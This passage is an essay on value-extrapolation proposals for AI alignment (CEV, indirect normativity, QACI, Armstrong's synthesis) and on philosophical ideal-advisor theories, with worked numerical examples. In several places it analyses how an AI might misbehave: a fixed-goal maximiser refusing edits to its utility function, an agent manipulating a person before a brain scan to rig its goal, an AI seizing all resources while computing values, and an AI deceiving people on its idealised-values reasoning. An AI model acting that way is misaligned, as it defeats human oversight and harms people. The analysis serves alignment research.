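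*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses a similar agent as a benchmark. Unlike most agents, it has already considered every finer way of describing its options. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and each sees only two options, to divide it or to fight over it. On reflection, the arborist realises that what matters is the seeds, and the baker realises that what matters is the rind. They can then divide the orange so that both get everything they wanted.

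In their model, an agent's present valuation of an option A must equal the valuation it expects to have after refining it:

U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

Here u₁ and u₂ are the values the agent will give to two versions of A, and q is the probability of getting the first version if it chooses A without specifying which. Suppose the arborist rates fighting at 4 and dividing at 5, but expects to find that dividing has two equally likely versions, worth 8 and 2. Their average is still 5, but after refining, the arborist can aim for the version worth 8, so refining first is worth 3. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, refining before acting has a positive expected value. Their result covers only agents that make their existing commitments more precise without changing them.

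Extrapolation therefore has work to do only if an agent's values are vague, conflicting, uncertain or open to revision by its own standards.

### A fixed goal that refers to a procedure

An agent can also extrapolate someone else's values. Such an agent can keep the same goal throughout, which is to maximise whatever utility function a certain procedure outputs when applied to that person, whereas the jade agent would end its reflection with a more definite goal of its own. But it has to learn about the person from evidence, which an agent extrapolating its own values doesn't need if it can read its own utility function.

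Let X be the utility function that the procedure would output. The agent can average over its guesses about X, as Dewey's agent averages over candidate functions, but here the procedure defines the right function exactly. If the procedure's inputs are fixed, X is already determined even if nobody has calculated it, just as a distant digit of π is.

Suppose that on Monday the agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that X counts paperclips and a 30 per cent chance that it counts staples. It can make 1,000 of either, so making paperclips has an expected value of 700 and making staples 300. On Tuesday, after more calculation, it lowers the probability for paperclips to 20 per cent and switches to staples, which now have an expected value of 800. It is still trying to maximise X, although its goal may seem to have changed. Like Dewey's agent, it keeps the same utility function while it learns,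 so on Monday it had reason to refuse an edit that would make it value paperclips permanently.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes realising that a maximiser with a constant utility function "won't let anyone tamper with its utility function". He then looked for a design that would let people correct the utility function, with a correction process that would survive self-modification.

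The agent will protect any mistakes in the procedure unless the procedure includes a way to correct them. To stop the agent from rigging X, the designers can use a scan of someone's brain taken last year. If the scan were due next week, the agent would have a reason to change that person's mind first.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), applies to the whole of humanity. As a procedure, it works roughly like this:

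1. Collect what the AI knows about each living person, perhaps including a complete readout of their brain, along with everything else it knows.
2. Predict what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together" with everyone else.
3. Measure how reliable each prediction is.
4. Find the wishes on which the extrapolated people strongly agree.
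5. Act on those wishes, which may include replacing this procedure with another.

In an easy case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew this, he would ask for box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky predicts that Fred would be horrified by the plan if he hated less, and concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

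Yudkowsky uses three measures of reliability:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. Fred might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can predict.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred might not want a banana if he got one, but complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

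In the fourth step, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so the step is not a majority vote. If we simply added up strengths, 10 people with preferences of strength 7 would outweigh 60 people with preferences of strength 1. But Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to measure strength or how much to subtract for muddle.

He requires stronger evidence for pursuing something than for preventing it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

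The same essay later questions some of these rules. Yudkowsky came to see CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure meant mainly to find out what procedure people would want instead. If it began with a rule that every decision must be a compromise, people would have to compromise even on whether to remove that rule. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. His later version, in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is simpler. Its target is what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it could, and knew and controlled themselves better, to the extent that most of them would predictably agree.

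Yudkowsky does not define the procedure mathematically. He calls its three measures ad hoc and refers to the central calculation as "something complicated". The two best-known objections are that nobody knows how to carry out the procedure and that people's extrapolated wishes might not agree.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV makes correct behaviour depend on solving the whole extrapolation problem. If the AI concluded that people's idealised selves would approve of some well-meant deception, it would deceive them. The paper instead proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which it argues almost any set of goals needs. Yudkowsky had argued against fixed principles because they leave no way to recover if the programmers choose badly. A floor protects people if the extrapolation goes wrong, but it may contain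 errors of its own that extrapolation could correct. For now the floor seems safer, because people can already check whether an AI is accurate, whereas nobody can run the extrapolation.

### Indirect normativity

Paul Christiano made extrapolation precise by starting with one person instead of everyone. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, considers his proposal an inadequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. But he thinks it was the first exact specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. The procedure is as follows:

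1. Record detailed data about one person's brain.
2. Define H as the model of that person that a brute-force search would find to explain the data.
3. Define T as an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory.
4. Suppose that H can use T for as long as H likes, and then outputs a number.
5. Define the agent's utility, U, as that number.

The agent can sensibly try to raise U even though U already has an exact definition, because H can use T to simulate worlds like Earth, including the agent, and then choose U's value according to what the agent does there. The agent's decision therefore makes a difference to U, much as a decision in Newcomb's problem makes a difference to what a predictor has already put in the box.

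The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. The definition is exact, but nobody could count the primes. The agent is supposed to reason about U without calculating it. For example, it could work out that H would give a low number to a world full of torture.

A reader discussing *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of the idea, showed why an exact definition might not be enough. Suppose the designers replace the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which no ordinary computer can recover the data. The definition still picks out the same H, because it allows an unlimited search for the data, but the agent can't learn from it that H dislikes torture. This is easier with the original data, but could still be too hard for a new AI with limited computing power. Christiano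 hoped that the agent could learn about H from the people around it, who already have good models of each other, though it would first have to realise that H resembles them.

An agent might also cause harm while it is still working out what H wants. More computing power would help it find out, so it might take over every resource it could, including those people need to survive.

Readers also worried that a person who spent decades alone deliberating on a moral question might become resentful and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H could begin by creating a pleasant environment and a community of simulated colleagues. But H's early choices could affect H's later values, and H would have to prevent such drift in a whole society as well as in one mind. H would also soon realise that the situation is hypothetical. If H's values were largely selfish, H might then direct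 the agent to benefit the simulated person instead of the person whose brain the designers had recorded.

A critic could generalise from these cases and argue that if we can already describe ways the deliberation would go wrong, its output can't simply be what we *mean* by good values.

The computer T is exactly defined, and so is U once the designers have settled on H and its surroundings. But they have to choose whose brain to use, at what age, in what environment and for how long. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that these are really ethical choices. For example, hungry people reason worse and are less generous, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But knowing what hunger is like helps people sympathise with those who suffer from it.

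The search could also find the wrong H. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, points out that the shortest description of a person's behaviour might be a description of the entire universe, if the laws of physics are simple and the person's brain is not. Or the search might pick out a more powerful agent that is simulating the person, and U could then depend on what that agent wanted.

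### The question-answer counterfactual interval

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) doesn't require a model of anyone's brain. It refers to a real person at a real computer, and asks what they would have written if a certain file had contained a different question. The formal version, which Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, set out in detail, works like this:

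1. Store a question file on a computer, and have a person write an answer some time later. Record a large amount of identifying data before the question appears, and more afterwards, before switching on the AI.
2. Consider every universe that a computer could simulate, with a weight for each, and search it for the identifying data and the question file.
3. Wherever they turn up, imagine replacing the question with another of the same length, such as "return a good scoring of actions".
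4. Search the future of that altered world for a signed answer to the new question.
5. Read the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives every available action a score from 0 to 1.
6. Combine the scores from all the matches. The AI takes the action that it expects to have the highest combined score.

The simplest way to combine the scores is to take their weighted average. If matches with 90 per cent of the weight give an action a score of 0.8, and the rest give it 0.1, its combined score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

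The search for a file uses pairs of programs. One program splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other rebuilds the state with a new file in place of the old one. Simpler and faster pairs get more weight. A complicated enough program could "find" any answer by generating it, so each answer must carry a signature that takes a lot of computation to produce. The answer can also be a program that runs further queries in the same way, so a person who ran out of time could pass their notes to another version of themselves.

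Leake and Persson work at the research group Orthogonal. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* explains why their goal refers to files. To maximise diamonds, an AI needs a definition of diamond that works in whatever physics turns out to be true. Under QACI, the AI only needs to locate some data that a person caused. This makes ontology change easier to handle, but the AI still has to recognise the file in its new physics. The drawback is that the person who answers has all the power, so if they wanted only diamonds, the AI would maximise diamonds.

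Leake and Persson give formulas for almost every step, but they assume, rather than construct, a suitable signature function, a language for the answers and an AI that can make good guesses about the scores. They also leave open whether to average the scores or use a bargaining rule, which might leave less room for threats between the scoring functions.

The main danger Leake and Persson discuss is finding the wrong file. Someone with enough computing power could copy the identifying data and the question, then supply their own answer. If those copies had 60 per cent of the weight, the attacker would have more influence over the average than the intended person. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by selecting the closest matches in time, but they don't prove that this always works.

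### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2019 to construct a utility function from the preferences a person has at about one moment, instead of imagining centuries of reflection. His procedure starts with *partial preferences*, which are comparisons between two situations that differ in one respect. For example, someone may wish they were rich and not poor, or think that an embarrassing mistake is worse if there are witnesses. The steps are:

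1. Find the partial preferences in the person's mental models. Many will appear only in response to a question, so consider how the person would answer brief questions that don't lead them into a new way of thinking.
2. Work out what the parts of each mental model refer to in the world.
3. Group similar preferences together, and extend each group so that it ranks all possible worlds.
4. Put the groups on a common scale and weight them by how strongly the person holds them.
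5. Use the person's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences, to raise or lower those weights.
6. Add everything up to get a single utility function.

In a simple version, with mᵢ as the adjustment from the fifth step, the result is

U(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ × mᵢ × Uᵢ(w)

where w is a possible world, Uᵢ is the ranking from group i, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose Jeffrey's smoker has a craving with a weight of 6 in favour of smoking and a concern for health with a weight of 4 against it. Without the fifth step, smoking wins by 2. If the smoker's wish to be free of the craving halves its weight, smoking loses by 3 to 4.

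Armstrong wanted a utility function because utility functions tend to be more stable under self-modification than other kinds of preference. He aimed for an adequate result rather than an elegant one, since an elegant theory might leave out something people care about.

Most of the procedure's steps don't yet have exact definitions, and the third is especially hard. Many people value happy experiences, but they have no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Armstrong expects to deal with such cases in the second step, by looking at the other ideas a person connects with a concept, but he accepts that current machine learning can't do this. Meta-preferences that refer to themselves are another problem. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so a rule that favoured simple preferences would make it stronger. Armstrong avoids such loops by ordering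 meta-preferences so that each applies only to those below it, but he leaves open how to handle preferences that don't fit this order.

Using a single moment reduces the opportunity to manipulate the person, but it also limits how much they can learn. Someone may want to adopt a new value if they hear a convincing argument for it, but Armstrong would count this only if a short argument could convince them. If only a long book would change their mind, they keep their old value.

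*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a test that accounts for changes in a person's preferences by using their actual later preferences. The test measures the person's dissatisfaction, D(τ; θ_T), with the course of events τ, given their final preferences θ_T, and requires it to stay below a chosen limit. Dissatisfaction is high if the person, looking back, would prefer some readily available alternative. On its own, the test would allow an AI to make people easy to satisfy, as the hedonistic agent does to itself, but it is one of several constraints in the paper.

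### Telling values from mistakes

Extrapolation has to start from a person's present values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer these values from behaviour alone, even if we know what the person would do in every possible situation.

One formal model describes a person with two components. The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. The *planner* p represents how the person reasons, including their biases, and turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) equals their actual policy. Any reward function can be part of a pair that fits, because a planner could produce the person's actual policy from every reward function.

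Suppose someone always takes an umbrella when it rains. Here are two explanations:

| Explanation | Reward for taking it | Reward for leaving it | How the person chooses | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to stay dry | 1 | −1 | Highest reward | Takes it |
| Wants to get wet | −1 | 1 | Lowest reward | Takes it |

Both explanations predict the same behaviour on every rainy day, so an agent that begins by giving each a probability of 50 per cent will still do so after a thousand days. Handing the person an umbrella then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and so does hiding it.

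The obvious answer is to prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes very little code, so the two explanations have nearly the same length. Three strange explanations are also among the shortest of all:

- The person has no preferences and just follows a fixed policy.
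- The person's only wish is to do exactly what they do, and they are perfectly rational.
- The person's only wish is to avoid doing what they do, and they are perfectly *irrational*.

These three explanations are so short because each can be built from the shortest pair of planner and reward function that fits. Running that planner on that reward function gives the person's policy, and a little more code turns the policy into any of the three explanations. If the shortest pair takes a million bits and the extra code takes 200, none of the three needs more than 1,000,200 bits.

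A sensible explanation probably needs more detail, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and in what circumstances. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the sensible explanation longer than the strange ones, but they offer this as an unproven conjecture.

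One possible reply is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain their values and their way of reasoning as separate parts, which would make the sensible explanation about as short as the strange ones. But the agent still couldn't use length to choose between them, and the explanation with the signs reversed would also be about as short.

A small difference in length could matter. A simplicity rule that halves the probability for each extra bit would make an explanation that is 10 bits shorter about 1,000 times as probable. But which explanation is shorter can depend on the programming language, and there is no agreed way to choose the language.

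Armstrong and Mindermann base their own answer on the fact that people constantly judge each other's values and mistakes, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for a small set to build into machines. One candidate is that people who complain after getting wet probably wanted to stay dry. Behaviour can't establish this, because someone who wanted to get wet and always chose badly might also complain.

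Designers can't rely on asking people which of their choices were mistakes, because the answers vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. When the psychologists Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, respondents disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Armstrong's synthesis uses evidence from inside the brain, which can differ between people who behave identically. For example, the mental model of someone carrying an umbrella might represent getting wet as bad. But Armstrong accepts that treating this part of the model as a preference is itself a normative assumption.

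Indirect normativity and QACI need only predict what a person would write. They leave it to the person to recognise their own mistakes, so they don't have to separate the person's values from their errors. But if someone chose the worst option by their own values, they would write the opposite of what they wanted, and the AI would carry it out. Both procedures therefore assume that what people write after careful thought tends to reflect their values. This assumption is far more plausible than the alternative, but an AI couldn't learn it from behaviour alone.

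## Whether reflection has one answer, and why an agent should follow it

Christiano's indirect normativity and QACI both define an exact answer as what one person would write in one particular situation. That person might have written something else if they had read the same books in a different order. So defining an answer exactly doesn't settle whether reflection has a single answer, or why anyone should follow it if it does.

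### Reflection as a repeated rule

Suppose Nadia cares about helping both strangers and her family. She gives strangers a weight w, from 0 to 1, and her family 1 − w. We can model a round of reflection as a rule T that turns her current weight w into a revised weight T(w), from which the next round starts. A *fixed point* is a weight that reflection leaves unchanged, so that T(w) = w.

| Rule | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.6 | Fixed points |
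|---|---|---|---|
| T(w) = 0.5w + 0.3 | 0.5, 0.55, 0.575, … towards 0.6 | Stays at 0.6 | 0.6 |
| T(w) = 3w² − 2w³ | 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, … towards 0 | 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, … towards 1 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| T(w) = 1 − w | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, … | 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, … | 0.5 |

With T(w) = 0.5w + 0.3, each round halves Nadia's distance from 0.6. She would end up there even if she had started out caring only about her family.

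With T(w) = 3w² − 2w³, whichever value is ahead gains weight. Nadia might reflect this way if she consulted three intuitions, each with an independent probability w of favouring strangers, and set her new weight to the probability that at least two of them do. That probability is 3w²(1 − w) + w³, which equals 3w² − 2w³. If she starts at 0.4 and keeps reflecting, she ends up caring only about her family, and if she starts at 0.6, only about strangers. Starting at 0.49 or 0.51 leads to the same two results.

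With T(w) = 1 − w, Nadia is so impressed by the objections to her current view that she swaps the two weights each time she reflects. She never settles on a view unless she starts at exactly 0.5.

### What fixed-point theorems guarantee

A rule is a *contraction* if it brings every pair of starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Formally, there must be a number c below 1 such that, for all x and y,

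|T(x) − T(y)| ≤ c × |x − y|

The contraction mapping theorem guarantees that such a rule has exactly one fixed point, and that repeated reflection approaches it from any starting point. It can't have two fixed points, because reflection would leave both where they were instead of bringing them closer together. The rule 0.5w + 0.3 is a contraction with c = 0.5, so two people who start as far apart as possible will be within 0.001 of each other after ten rounds. The rule 3w² − 2w³ is not a contraction, because it moves people at 0.4 and 0.6 further apart, to 0.352 and 0.648. The rule 1 − w is not a contraction either, because it leaves the distance between people unchanged.

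Brouwer's theorem assumes less. The rule must be continuous, so that the revised values do not jump as the present ones vary. The set of possible values must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible sets of values is also possible. It must also be compact, which for lists of weights means that the set is bounded and includes its boundary. Schauder's theorem extends this to spaces with infinitely many dimensions, which we would need if no finite list of weights could describe an agent's values.

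Both theorems guarantee that a fixed point exists. With a single weight, this is because T(0) can't be below 0 and T(1) can't be above 1, so a continuous graph of T must meet the line T(w) = w somewhere. But there may be several fixed points, and reflection may never reach any of them. All the rules in the table satisfy Brouwer's conditions, including the one that cycles.

Without continuity, there may be no fixed point. Suppose Nadia devotes herself entirely to strangers whenever her weight is below 0.5, and entirely to her family whenever it is 0.5 or more. Then every possible weight changes after one round.

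Nothing ensures that real reflection meets the conditions for a single answer. The same argument can persuade one person and make another more opposed, which moves their views further apart. People also change how they reflect, so the rule may differ from one round to the next.

A single answer need not be a good one either. A drug that removed nine-tenths of Nadia's concern for strangers with each dose would follow the rule T(w) = 0.1w. This is a contraction, so repeated doses would bring anyone's concern for strangers toward 0.

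### Goals about changing goals

An engineer could try to build an agent whose reflection does settle down. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving it a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals may change. In the simplest version, G(t) is the agent's set of top-level goals at time t, d measures the distance between two such sets, and N is a fixed interval. The agent tries to ensure that

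d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N))

for some c below 1. Each change must therefore be smaller than the last. If c is 0.5 and the last change moved a weight by 0.2, the next must be smaller than 0.1, the one after that smaller than 0.05, and all the later changes together come to less than 0.2.

This resembles the contraction condition, but it compares successive steps in one agent's history, while the theorem compares different starting points. Suppose c is 0.6 and each change is half the size of the last. One agent could move from 0.2 to 0.3, then 0.35, and so on towards 0.4. Another could move from 0.7 to 0.8, then 0.85, and so on towards 0.9. Both satisfy the metagoal, but they stay 0.5 apart.

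Goertzel applies the theorem to a different rule, which describes how the probabilities of the agent's possible states change over a longer period. He argues informally that the metagoal would make this rule a contraction on average, and lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the environment might disturb the agent's goals faster than the metagoal steadies them, the measure of distance might miss important changes, or there might be several stable sets of goals. Even if the argument succeeds, he expects random disturbances to keep the goals fluctuating slightly. In more flexible versions, the agent may also revise the metagoal and the measure of distance, but these revisions must shrink too.

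Goertzel's other metagoals allow goals to keep changing at a moderate pace. In one, the agent limits each change to some amount k and tries to develop in a way likely to satisfy the conditions of Schauder's theorem. It also searches among possible self-modifications, perhaps by simulating them in detail. The fixed point is then a stable overall pattern of behaviour, within which particular goals may appear and disappear. But limiting the size of each change doesn't limit the total change, since with k at 0.01 a weight can still go from 0 to 1 in 100 steps.

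Goertzel wants to make stability more likely, not to guarantee it, and his metagoals could help. But an agent's final values could still depend on where it started, and the metagoals give no reason to prefer those values to others that would have been equally stable.

### The order of arguments

Two people can start with the same values, hear the same arguments and end up with different values because they heard the arguments in a different order. Suppose an argument for strangers moves the weight Nadia gives them halfway towards 1, and an argument for her family moves it halfway towards 0. Each is a contraction by itself. If she starts at 0.5 and hears the argument for strangers first, she goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. If she hears the argument for her family first, she goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625.

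If she then reflects by the rule 3w² − 2w³, her weight ends up at 0 in the first case and at 1 in the second. Hearing both arguments repeatedly would not help, because her weight would approach a cycle between 1/3 and 2/3, and her final view would depend on which argument she heard last.

Evidence about facts needn't have this effect. Suppose Nadia thinks rain and sunshine equally likely, then sees one forecast that multiplies the odds of rain by four and another that halves them. She ends up with odds of 2 to 1 for rain, whichever she sees first. Probability theory determines how much each forecast should count, given how likely that forecast would be in each kind of weather. No similar rule determines how far an argument should move Nadia's values, unless she already has one, as Dewey's agent does.

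Experiences can have stronger effects, since they also influence which experiences come next. If Nadia spends a year working in a refugee camp, she may make friends there who lead her to similar work, while a year nursing her father may keep her close to home. Living longer might let her do both, but the first experience would already have changed her by the time she began the second.

### Ideal advisors

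Moral philosophers have their own reasons for asking what people would want on reflection. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible, so her desire is a poor guide to what would benefit her. Someone who thinks a person's good depends on what that person wants therefore has reason to consider what that person would want if they knew more.

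Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls relevant information to mind at appropriate times. He counted the desires that survive this as rational, and held that what is good for a person is what it would be rational for them to want.

Peter Railton looked instead at what a fully informed and rational version of the person would want the *actual* person to want. The difference matters because the actual person and the informed version have different needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a 2012 post that crazy88 co-wrote, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. They should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them wouldn't want to, since it would already know.

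In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which he takes to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He takes valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, so Jeffrey's smoker desires cigarettes but may value abstaining.

### Whether one advisor could know enough

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that people can represent the same facts in many ways, which can affect their desires differently. For example, Nadia could learn about a famine from a table of deaths or from a film about one child. Both could be accurate and complete in what they cover, but the film might move her much more. Telling her to represent the facts "vividly" doesn't determine which version should count, and showing her both raises the problem of order again.

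crazy88 and a co-author summarise four objections that Sobel raised to ideal-advisor theories in 1994. One is that a person's outlook changes, so the idealised versions of them at 20 and at 60 might give different advice. Two others start from the claims that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias. To avoid that bias, the advisor might live every life in turn, forget each one before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like having lived it, and the process might drive the advisor mad.

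The remaining objection is that an advisor used to near-perfection might see ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and advise the person to die. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky suggests that this advice would come from judging outcomes as losses relative to the advisor's own condition, a habit that already makes human choices inconsistent. An advisor with consistent preferences over outcomes would not make this mistake.

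Connie Rosati went further and doubted that a single ideal advisor is a coherent idea. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, explains the argument through two kinds of choice. Someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream can try both and remain the same person, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to adapt so completely to each that it had no personality of its own from which to prefer one.

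Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. The objection is also limited to theories that require *full* information. A theory could instead ask what a person would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. This gives the advisor less authority, because the person may be unable to take in some important things about a life.

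Yudkowsky suggests a different way to avoid living every life, which is to judge possible lives by one's present values. He expects that if he became addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. This approach works well for addiction, but less well when only the changed person could see what was good about a life, as may happen with transformative experiences.

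A third approach uses many advisors. In the parliamentary model, which crazy88 and a co-author adapt from Bostrom, versions of the person who have developed along different paths vote and trade with each other. The model combines conflicting advice without requiring any member to live every life. But this means no member can compare all the lives, and someone has to choose the members. If most of the person's possible lives would drive them mad, most members chosen at random would be mad.

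### Whether the advisor's wishes matter to the person

Rosati also argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that even an advisor who knew enough might care about different things. For example, an advisor to a tactless person needs empathy to understand how much that person hurts their friends. If the person has no empathy, the advisor's wishes may not move them. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would order chocolate pie.

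*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind this, which is that the standards for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to their own goals. Sarch (2010) rejects the stronger claim that something can be good for a person only if they are capable of caring about it, and argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for that claim succeeds. If Sarch is right, the advisor could be correct about what is good for the tactless person, but it would still be unclear why that person should follow the advice, given what they now want.

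Rosati added that these theories identify a person with their current motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are among their motives. If the tactless person wishes they were kinder, an empathetic advisor's advice reflects something they already care about. Rosati's objection still applies to someone with no such wish.

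### Indeterminacy, circularity and passivity

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised three problems for the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value.

The first is indeterminacy. Suppose you are an altruist, and a certain novel would turn you into an egoist even though it contains no false statements or logical errors. Should your idealised self read it? You may see the novel as brainwashing now, but you would see it as a revelation after reading it. If the only facts about value are facts about what your idealised self would think, they can't settle which reaction is correct.

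Defining the right reflection procedure as the one you would choose if you were idealised is circular. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting system is the one that would win a vote held under the best voting system. Requiring the resulting values to endorse the procedure doesn't help much, because this is too easy to satisfy. If someone brainwashed you into valuing only paperclips, you would probably be glad they had, since it led to more paperclips.

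Trying to avoid the circle leads to a regress:

1. Nadia wants to improve her values, so she needs a procedure for idealising them.
2. Procedures differ in ways that matter, such as how much weight they give to simple principles and how much to intuitions about cases. Facts about the world don't determine which is best, so she needs values to choose between them.
3. If she uses her present values, the ones she wanted to check are in charge of the checking.
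4. If she uses idealised values, she needs a procedure for idealising those, which brings her back to step 1.

She could stop at some chosen point, such as whatever ten copies of her would conclude after thinking for a thousand years. But it is hard to say why she shouldn't use a hundred copies and a million years, or a second team to check the first. Brandt's procedure also stops at a point that isn't neutral. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that the procedure assumes analysis and self-scrutiny are more valuable than intuition and spontaneity. The paper accepts this assumption as a necessary condition of rational dialogue.

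Carlsmith's third problem is passivity. Suppose you should do whatever you would do if you were fully informed, and imagine that you now are. To learn what you should do, you have to find out what you would do. But that depends on what you decide, and you were waiting for the theory's answer before deciding. Someone has to choose without looking for a further advisor to copy.

Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing them, and that they do this throughout reflection. He describes a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend assumed he would have to obey that self. The discovery would be one more fact about the friend, and he could still reject the idealised self and the procedure that led to it.

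This accounts for a real freedom, but it weakens the idea that reflection can correct us. If Nadia may reject any result, she needs some way to tell a good rejection from a stubborn one. Carlsmith says he hasn't fully worked out how such choices can avoid being arbitrary.

### Accepting what many procedures agree on

One response is to follow reflection only where the choice of procedure doesn't matter. Suppose Nadia finds three procedures reasonable, and they would lead her to weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 on strangers. She has some money to give to strangers, her family or both. Giving it all to one group would do that group 10 units of good, while dividing it would do each group 6 units, because the first part of any gift does the most good.

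| Option | w = 0.3 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to strangers | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| All to family | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Divide it | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Waste it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three procedures imply that wasting the money would be a mistake, but they differ on the best option. Reflection can therefore rule some things out even if it has no single answer. Arbital predicts a similar pattern across people, since nearly everyone might agree on reflection that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings.

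How much the procedures agree depends on which ones we allow. If we added brainwashing someone to love waste to the three procedures, they would no longer all reach the same verdict. We exclude brainwashing because we already distrust it, so this response still relies on present values.

Nadia may also lose something by waiting for agreement. If she is already sure that she should care for her father, a procedure that might change her mind puts something she values at risk. She has much more to gain from it if she is undecided.

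### Letting present values choose

Nadia could openly use her present values to choose the procedure. They are the only values she has, and relying on them avoids an advisor whose concerns are alien to her. But she may be as divided about procedures as she is about strangers and family. If she resents a colleague and wishes she didn't, she also needs a reason why the wish should override the resentment, since both are desires.

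She could also choose the wrong procedure, such as one that shielded her from unwelcome facts. She can reduce this risk by looking at where each procedure would lead before committing to one, and rejecting any that would make her abandon something she treasures. But she would then be judging each procedure by her present values, which may themselves be wrong. A slave owner who did the same could have rejected every line of thought that led to abolition.

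A weaker veto seems better. If a result shocks Nadia, she could examine how the procedure reached it before deciding whether to reject it. The regress would continue, because she would judge the explanation by values she hasn't checked, but she could examine every value at some point.

### Treating the result as evidence

crazy88 and a co-author distinguish defining what is good for someone from finding out about it. A definition must give a plausible answer in every case, while a method of finding out only has to be reasonably accurate. They see CEV as a method, so some objections that would be fatal to an ideal-advisor theory may only show that CEV will sometimes be wrong.

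That is a good reply for practical purposes, but the result of reflection can be imperfect evidence of what is good for Nadia only if there is a fact about what is good for her apart from that result.

Reflection can still give her evidence about things she already cares about. Suppose a procedure would lead her to give more to strangers because she would learn that her family doesn't need the money. She can act on that now, without deferring to anyone. If the procedure would lead her there because a persuasive speaker had weakened her affection for her family, she can ignore it. The distinction between learning and alteration lets her take advice from several idealised selves without obeying any of them. The distinction helps her less when a result depends on concepts she can't yet understand, because she then can't tell which kind of change produced it.

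### Appealing to moral facts

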